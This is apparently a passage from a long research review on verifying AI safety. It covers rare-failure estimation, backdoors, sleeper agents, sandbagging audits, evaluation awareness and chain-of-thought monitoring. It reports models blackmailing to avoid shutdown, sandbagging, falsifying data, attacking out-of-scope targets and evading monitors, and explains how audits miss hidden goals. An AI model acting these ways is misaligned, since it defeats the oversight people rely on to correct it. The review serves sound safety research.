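The risk is greater when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that such directions often change the output more than the whole state does. In one published case, a single direction scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the answer by 3 units and the whole state moves it by 1, the rest must move it back by about 2. A method that rewards large effects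 will tend to find such parts. When they changed the training objective to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenders of a learned-direction method replied to Makelov and colleagues that the method's explanations could still predict and control the model. That is enough for steering a model, but understanding why it acts as it does without intervention requires knowing which route it normally uses.

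Gurnee and colleagues did not train their directions to make the swaps succeed, which reduces this concern. But in tests that swapped countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. The extra 25 successes are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a double-strength swap can add more of a concept than the model ever had.

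### Many explanations for one network

Even if every intervention works through the network's normal routes, several explanations may pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. They checked whether explanations were identifiable using networks small enough for a computer to try a huge number of possible explanations.

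Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, and together they had 159 possible placements in the network.

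The number of explanations rose steeply as the networks grew, but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. No network in the main size comparison had exactly one valid circuit interpretation. Nobody knows how far these results apply to large language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

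The XOR explanations all predict the same outputs, so any of them will do for someone who only wants to predict outputs. But people can test a language model on only a few of its possible inputs, and explanations that make the same predictions for those inputs may make different ones for others. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, or because it recognises phrases from its training. Both explanations could pass every test until someone makes a dangerous request in unfamiliar words. Researchers can design that test once they have thought of both explanations, but Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong hypotheses can miss the actual causal structure.

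### What an explanation leaves out

Researchers often fail to find a good explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features lead to a particular output. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues say that J-lens readings usually make sense in the middle layers, but they have not measured how often. The 70% success rate for their swaps measures whether one intervention worked on questions chosen to need an intermediate step, not how much of the model's processing the researchers understood, so it can't be compared with Lindsey and colleagues' estimate.

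Even a successful explanation may cover only part of what the model does. In the test with the Spanish passage, the swap changed which language the model reported but not which language it wrote in, so the model must also have used information about the language in some other form. Someone who tested only the reports could easily have concluded that they had found all of the model's information about the language.

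Intervention tests can provide good evidence that a mechanism is present and affects the output. They can rarely show that no other mechanism matters, because that is a claim about everything else in the network. If either of two circuits is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one at a time changes nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing components in pairs would reveal the mistake, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Causal scrubbing helps by replacing everything outside the explanation at once, though only for the inputs researchers try. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input, but so far only for very small networks.

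To make a decision about safety, people often need to know that an explanation leaves out nothing important. If the J-lens shows "manipulation" while a model edits a file, investigators have a lead they can check against other evidence. Nanda expects the tool to be more useful for suggesting such hypotheses than for confirming them. Investigators learn much less if the lens shows nothing alarming. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these concepts is enough to catch every sophisticated plan. The lens might miss a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced until it is as automatic as continuing a passage in Spanish, or a plan that depends on a concept for which the model's vocabulary has no single word.

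## Can tests on today's systems confirm how an AI will behave in the worst case?

Tests of a model's behaviour are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Suppose a developer claims that its model never goes beyond what its users have authorised. This worst-case claim covers every situation, so one confirmed failure in an internal test refutes it, even if nobody knows how often the model would fail in public use.

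Even if a model passes all its tests, developers can't conclude from the results alone how it will behave in the worst case. They tested only a sample of inputs, and users may send others. The model may also behave differently in real use than it did under artificial test conditions. To draw conclusions about future systems, developers must also assume that more capable models will resemble today's.

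### From sampled inputs to all inputs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. If the true rate were above 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

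After a million tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Testers would need a billion tests without a failure to lower that to three. The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the model fails whenever a prompt contains a phrase that never occurs in the test set, more tests from that set won't reveal the failure.

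A model's output also depends on chance, because language models usually choose each word at random according to a set of probabilities. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

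Another language model judged the answers, and with this many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. Its error rate was probably lower, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo. But some of the 74% could still be false alarms.

### Searching for failures

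Testers can also search for failures deliberately. In one kind of *adversarial search*, a program calculates which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. In another, an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. These methods can find failures that random sampling would almost always miss. But finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

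A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. No known search could find an input that produces a particular output, even though we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Developers can train a model on the failures they find, but Wu and Hilton note that this generally gives poor protection against failures found by other search methods.

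### Estimating failures too rare to observe

In *importance sampling*, researchers sample from an altered model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. Each failure counts for:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 attempts, the altered model produces about 50 of them, with a total weight of about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 1 in 10,000, the real model's rate. If the researchers had sampled the real model 500 times, they would probably have seen no harmful answers.

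Angell and colleagues made their altered models by pushing the original model's internal activity in a direction that made harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that ordinary rewording can change the risk enormously. When another AI rephrased a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low for another.

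Importance sampling can miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the real model fails in two ways equally often, but the altered model fails in the second way only once in a million attempts. In 500 attempts the researchers will almost certainly miss the second kind of failure, so their estimate will be half the true rate, and nothing in their data will show the error.

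Yang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by training the altered model towards the failure while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is useful precision for such rare events. But each estimate is for one fixed prompt, and the researchers have to specify the failure before training can move the model towards it.

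Wu and Hilton studied failures that depend on the input. They used three small language models with one to four layers, and counted it as a failure when a model ranked a particular token first on a random input. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get reference probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

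Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to look for inputs that produced the token. Two others, called *activation extrapolation*, do not need to find such an input. The better of these splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. From 65,536 inputs it can make about 4.3 billion artificial patterns of activity, and it calculates how many would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, though both approaches beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it might work when searching for such inputs is infeasible. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without first finding an example of it.

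Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. It assumes that the two parts of the activity are independent but ensures only that they are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme at the same time.

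The paper's own method works in stages. If 10% of cases reach a first warning level, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, then one case in a million reaches the sixth. Researchers need only enough cases at each level to estimate a 10% chance. The results were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the real activity didn't have the statistical shape the method assumed. Which method is better depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone deciding whether to release a model may prefer estimates that are too high, since an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous model.

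*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged search that needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can apply it to commercial systems. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. But they generated the prompts artificially, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. The researchers use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in the failure, and devote more of their samples to those.

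### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Developers also want to know about queries they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each test query produces a harmful answer. They then ask how the highest such chance, p, would grow as the number of queries, n, increases. They assume that, for large enough n:

log(1/p) = C × n^(−k)

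The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest of 10 queries has a one in 100 million (10^−8) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10% chance. Developers could then predict a serious problem at 10,000 queries after testing 100 and seeing nothing harmful.

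Jones and colleagues gave Claude models 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and used the results to predict the highest risk among 90,000 such requests. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of predictions were that close, and 34% of all predictions were too low. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment with complete answers, and in one where the models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

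Angell and colleagues applied the same statistical theory to their own estimates. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. However, they split the set at random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which would have made the prediction easier.

All these methods rely on some regularity that connects rare failures to what researchers can observe. That regularity would be absent in a model that always fails when a prompt contains one particular ten-digit number but otherwise behaves well.

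| Method | Assumption about rare failures | Why it would probably miss the number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | They appear in a large enough sample of similar inputs | A random ten-digit number matches once in 10 billion tries |
| Importance sampling | The altered model or inputs produce every important kind of failure | Nobody knows which number to make more likely |
| Recombining internal activity | The parts vary independently | The activity that responds to the number may be absent from the sample |
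| Staged search | Milder cases lead towards severe ones | A nearly correct number may have no effect |
| Redirecting effort to promising half-written answers | The model's internal activity gives early signs of failure | Without the number, there may be no signs |
| Extrapolating from the riskiest queries | Unseen queries continue the same curve | The number creates a jump that the curve doesn't predict |

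We can't tell from the published results how often real failures are like this. To check their estimates, researchers need failures whose true probability they can measure, which mostly limits them to small models or fairly common failures. Jones and colleagues made predictions for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, because checking forecasts for real deployments would have been too expensive.

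### From test conditions to real use

The inputs in a test may also differ from those in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that most tests before release cover too few situations, don't represent real use, and are generally recognisable as tests, which can change a model's behaviour. They instead replay real conversations that people had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at some point, and have the new model write the next response, then measure how often it misbehaves. OpenAI announced this method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

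Williams and colleagues compared the predictions for GPT-5.4 with its behaviour after release. For categories of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts. When they tried to predict the rates themselves, their method was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by that much, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Replaying conversations therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently, which is also when developers most need a warning.

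Replaying the work of an agent that uses tools is much harder. If a new model issues a different command from the old one, the researchers need to know how the files, network services and other programs would have responded. The old conversations also come from people using the old model, and Jones and colleagues point out that users may find new uses for a more capable model and that attackers may adapt their prompts to it. Replays are no better than other direct tests at finding very rare failures, because the 3/n bound still applies.

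Developers can learn more by releasing a model gradually and watching what happens, as long as they can correct the failures they find. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot flatters its users. But if an AI disabled its own monitoring when it had a real opportunity, it might be too late to correct the failure, so gradual release is a poor way to find out whether an AI would do that.

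### From today's models to more capable ones

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", when an AI first becomes capable enough that a failure would kill everyone. They can't test this case safely beforehand, so they have to rely on tests of AIs too weak to kill everyone, and he expects many of the most serious problems not to appear in those AIs. For example, an AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it.

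In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that developers haven't yet faced the hardest problems. Developers can still read a model's work and tell whether something is wrong. The misaligned behaviour they have found so far was easy to confirm, partly because models wrote down their misaligned reasons.

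Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because this rewards them for acquiring resources and influence. He thinks such training is likely to produce agents with long-term goals, and that most such agents would pretend to be aligned to protect those goals. In early 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later, he still considered it the most concerning possibility. Developers had done little of this training by then, so good behaviour in existing models was weak evidence that the problem would not arise. He wants researchers to study the problem in advance by building model organisms that have it.

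In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can still learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. A pilot's first solo landing is also a first attempt with serious consequences, but hours of practice with an instructor make it much safer. Practice helps only if it is similar enough to the solo landing, so the dispute is largely about how different the first critical try will be from the experiments before it.

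Leike expects the difference to be manageable. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the path from current models to an automated alignment researcher "looks pretty continuous", so developers can improve their safeguards step by step. He was nervous in early 2025, when several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on tests or deceived people. But Anthropic's later models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one group of serious failures, which included blackmail to avoid shutdown.

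These results are good evidence that developers can fix failures they recognise, but weaker evidence about failures that an audit misses. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the Anthropic models in Leike's comparison, but it was also among the models that Greenblatt found overselling their work on difficult tasks. Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what the models do, and that nobody has solved alignment for models whose work people can't understand.

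He also argues that people can leave aligning a superintelligence to an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, provided they can trust it to do that research. He expects that they will still be able to read its work. If he is right, tests on today's models only have to support a fairly short step, and later tests would support later steps. But an error at one step could affect the next. If developers trust a misaligned model to help train its successor, that model could pass on its goals even if it could never take over by itself.

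A model's behaviour can change suddenly even if its capabilities improve gradually. Suppose a model would try to escape its developers' control only if it had at least a 90% chance of success, and that over five versions its chance rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 95%. It would first try to escape in the fifth version, so tests of the first four would show no attempts unless researchers tricked the model into believing its chance was at least 90%.

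Real models may be less careful. A model that overestimated its chances would act too early and fail, which would give developers some warning. Hubinger reports that some models already try to hide their misalignment and do it badly, which supports this possibility. The warning is useful only if developers find out why the model made the attempt. If they just train the model until the visible attempts stop, they may be left with one that hides its intentions better.

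Christiano and Leike's view would gain support if predictions that researchers wrote down before testing each new model stayed accurate as models improved. It would also gain support if milder versions of each serious failure had already appeared in weaker models, and the fixes for those models still worked. Serious failures without any earlier signs, or predictions that became less accurate with each generation, would support Yudkowsky and Hubinger. If long-term training in Hubinger's proposed model organisms experiments regularly produced models that passed the usual audits while pursuing other goals, the good audit results of today's models would be much less reassuring.

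One clear case of a sudden, serious failure would show that such failures can happen, but evidence for continuity builds up slowly. If ten generations of models brought no dangerous surprise, and we treated them as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a surprise in the next generation would still be about 26%. Even that may be too optimistic, because each generation is more capable than the last and so isn't a random draw from the same population.

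## Can anyone verify that a trained model has no hidden goals?

A *hidden goal* is an objective, or a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, that a trained model has but does not show in ordinary testing. Auditors can confirm that a model has a hidden goal by finding situations in which it reliably pursues that goal, but they can't confirm in the same way that it has none. An audit that finds no hidden goal is reassuring only if it would have found one had it existed.

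### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no practical search can find certain hidden behaviours. A *backdoor* makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal, the *trigger*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example by adjusting the last digits of the requested amount.

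"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company could hide a backdoor in any model from auditors who can submit inputs but can't look inside it, assuming, as cryptographers do, that digital signatures can't feasibly be forged. A *digital signature* is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the model's answer when it finds one. An auditor would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help the auditor make new ones.

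Another theorem covers auditors who can see all the model's parameters and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. For every efficient auditing procedure A:

P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honest model) ≈ 0

For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no practical auditor can tell a model with a planted backdoor from a normally trained one. Both proofs rely on unproven assumptions. For random Fourier features, which combine many randomly chosen functions of the input, they assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For neural networks with one hidden layer, they assume that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random network.

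The theorems may not describe goals that arise in ordinary training, because both constructions need someone who designs the trigger and keeps the key. Ordinary training has no such person, and there is no known reason for it to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. Nobody has proved the second result for large language models either. A goal that guides a model in many situations also gives auditors more to find than a trigger that only the key's holder can produce. The theorems are more relevant if the developer is malicious, or if people let an untrustworthy AI train its successor, because either could design a trigger and keep the key.

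*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that training examples could create such a lock. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule. If training teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it relied on a hard cryptographic problem.

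But Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown goal doesn't have. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rather than detecting that a model has one. It makes cryptographic concealment less likely in ordinary training, but a goal can be hard to find without being cryptographically hidden.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could check that the company ran the agreed training algorithm with honestly chosen random numbers, instead of trying to detect tampering in the finished model. This would protect customers against tampering, but it would not rule out a hidden goal produced by honest training.

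### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model, known as a model organism, and asking auditors to find it. Much of this work followed the 2024 *sleeper agents* experiments, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in language models could survive safety training. Adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, could also hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Later researchers detected these models with simple *probes*, which look for a particular pattern in a network's internal activity. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) says it remains open whether probes would also detect deceptive models that had undergone adversarial training.

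In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward while concealing that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with different kinds of access. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only query the model and could not see its parameters or training data, did not. One model is too few to estimate how often such audits succeed, and people who already know the objective can't repeat the investigation.

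In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models to test it. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for one country's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

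The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Both types had the same behaviours, so the difference came from how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them.

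The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some models. On one model, the investigator identified scepticism towards AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, but in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active in the network. A method for making the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the model's outputs often included confessions to faults it didn't have.

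Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators could fail even when they had relevant evidence. The researchers think it is hard to come up with the right hypothesis but easy to check whether evidence supports it. An AI that proposed good hypotheses could therefore help human auditors a lot, even if the auditors didn't trust it.

Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower behaviour, loyalty to one politician. Auditors using fixed sets of queries never detected it unless they knew who the politician was.

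These success rates are also poor evidence about false alarms, because every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour and an investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included innocent models. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared two models that performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three innocent models with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models.

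The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing which models do it, at least when they have a correct example of the right task.

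The team that made the models could prove which ones were sandbagging by showing that their scores rose when given the password. The auditors didn't have the password, so they had only suspicions. With so few models and one team of auditors, the experiment can't give reliable error rates, but it shows that auditors need to confirm a suspected hidden goal before treating it as a finding.

### What a clean audit is worth

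How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how likely a hidden goal was beforehand and how often the audit would catch one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models (5%) have a hidden goal, and the audit catches 80% of them with no false alarms. It catches 40 and passes the other 10, along with the 950 models that have no hidden goal. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance (10 in 960) of having a hidden goal.

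In general, if p is the chance of a hidden goal before the audit and d is the share of such goals that the audit catches:

P(hidden goal, given a clean audit) = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the audit catches only 10% of the hidden goals, 45 of the 995 models that pass still have one. That is about 4.5%, barely below the original estimate of 5%.

| Hidden goals caught | Missed, out of 50 | Models that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that one has a hidden goal |
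|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 960 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25 | 975 | 2.6% |
| 22% | 39 | 989 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 45 | 995 | 4.5% |

The same audit could belong in the first row for planted goals and in the last row for goals that arise naturally. Developers who measured the 80% rate on planted goals would then think they had cut the risk almost fivefold, when they had cut it by only a tenth.

Planted goals could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, interpretable part of what a network represents, while natural goals might be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models never needed to write down a plan that auditors could read. A model that reached the same behaviour through its own reasoning might reveal its plan, or might adapt to resist the auditors.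 *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

To measure an audit's success rate on natural hidden goals, researchers would need models they already knew had such goals. They could use the cases developers have found, but these would mostly be the ones that are easy to find. Suppose there are 100 natural hidden goals and developers have found 10. If a new audit finds 9 of those 10, its apparent success rate is 90%, even if it would find none of the other 90.

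Researchers can narrow the gap by training models in realistic ways that might produce a hidden goal, without specifying the goal themselves. They would still need an independent way to find out which models had acquired one. The initial 5% is also a judgement. Someone who starts at 50% would still estimate a 17% chance of a hidden goal after a clean result from an audit that catches 80% of them.

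### When a model recognises the test

A detection rate may also fall if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, reported evidence that OpenAI's models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test. Anthropic's blackmail experiment provided similar evidence, though its intervention may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote.

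Models can recognise tests fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best within its family. In one comparison, every model rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than text by other models, so researchers who ignore which model wrote the text may misjudge this ability. The scores also don't measure how often a model considers whether it is being tested when no one asks.

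Researchers can look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the reasoning it writes before it answers. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, a probe could partly separate test prompts from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's readings hardly predicted which responses contained one. The probe may have picked up differences in style or topic rather than anything like a belief that the model was being tested. If so, we can't infer from the probe that the models were silently aware, but the lack of written signs still isn't evidence that they were unaware.

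OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with a simulator supplying the responses of files and programs. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so this awareness could have contributed to the improvement. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is moderately reassuring, but OpenAI could leave out only the tasks in which a model had put its awareness into words.

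Apollo Research found higher rates of awareness in its own tests of Astra, 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

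A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly forbade internet access. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But other models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a model that attacks only when it believes its targets are simulated could still attack real ones.

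A developer could make tests more realistic, or interfere with the model's internal signs of awareness of being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the original test was too favourable, but if it stays the same, the intervention may have failed to make the model treat the test as real.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is also one of the main sources of evidence about why a model acted as it did. A wrong answer may look the same whether the model made a mistake or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

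In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because Astra tended to write less and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in some tests. For example, researchers sometimes added a hint that influenced Astra's answer, and its reasoning then gave a plausible justification that did not mention the hint.

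OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. On one question, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. This shows that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with how it reached its answer, although following such an instruction isn't deception.

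When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, including when deliberately doing badly on a test. These experiments measure whether Astra can evade detection when told to, not how often it would try on its own. Monitors that could also see its actions were much better at detecting sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing its reasoning down. But the range of such tasks has grown considerably. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, calls OpenAI's confidence about this kind of hidden reasoning unjustified. The objection seems fair, because failing to find hidden reasoning, like failing to find a hidden goal, doesn't show that there is none.

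OpenAI released Astra despite these results partly because it did better than Sol in alignment tests. But evaluation awareness makes those tests less informative, and researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to detect that awareness. If the reasoning becomes less informative, researchers could mistake a drop in written mentions of being tested for a drop in evaluation awareness.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the reasoning directly. Doing so could have taught the model to write what graders want to see, and OpenAI has said it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind. It is also quite confident that Astra's new architecture is not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the architecture still alarmed several safety experts. The architecture uses looped Transformers,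 which can process information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

### Combining imperfect methods

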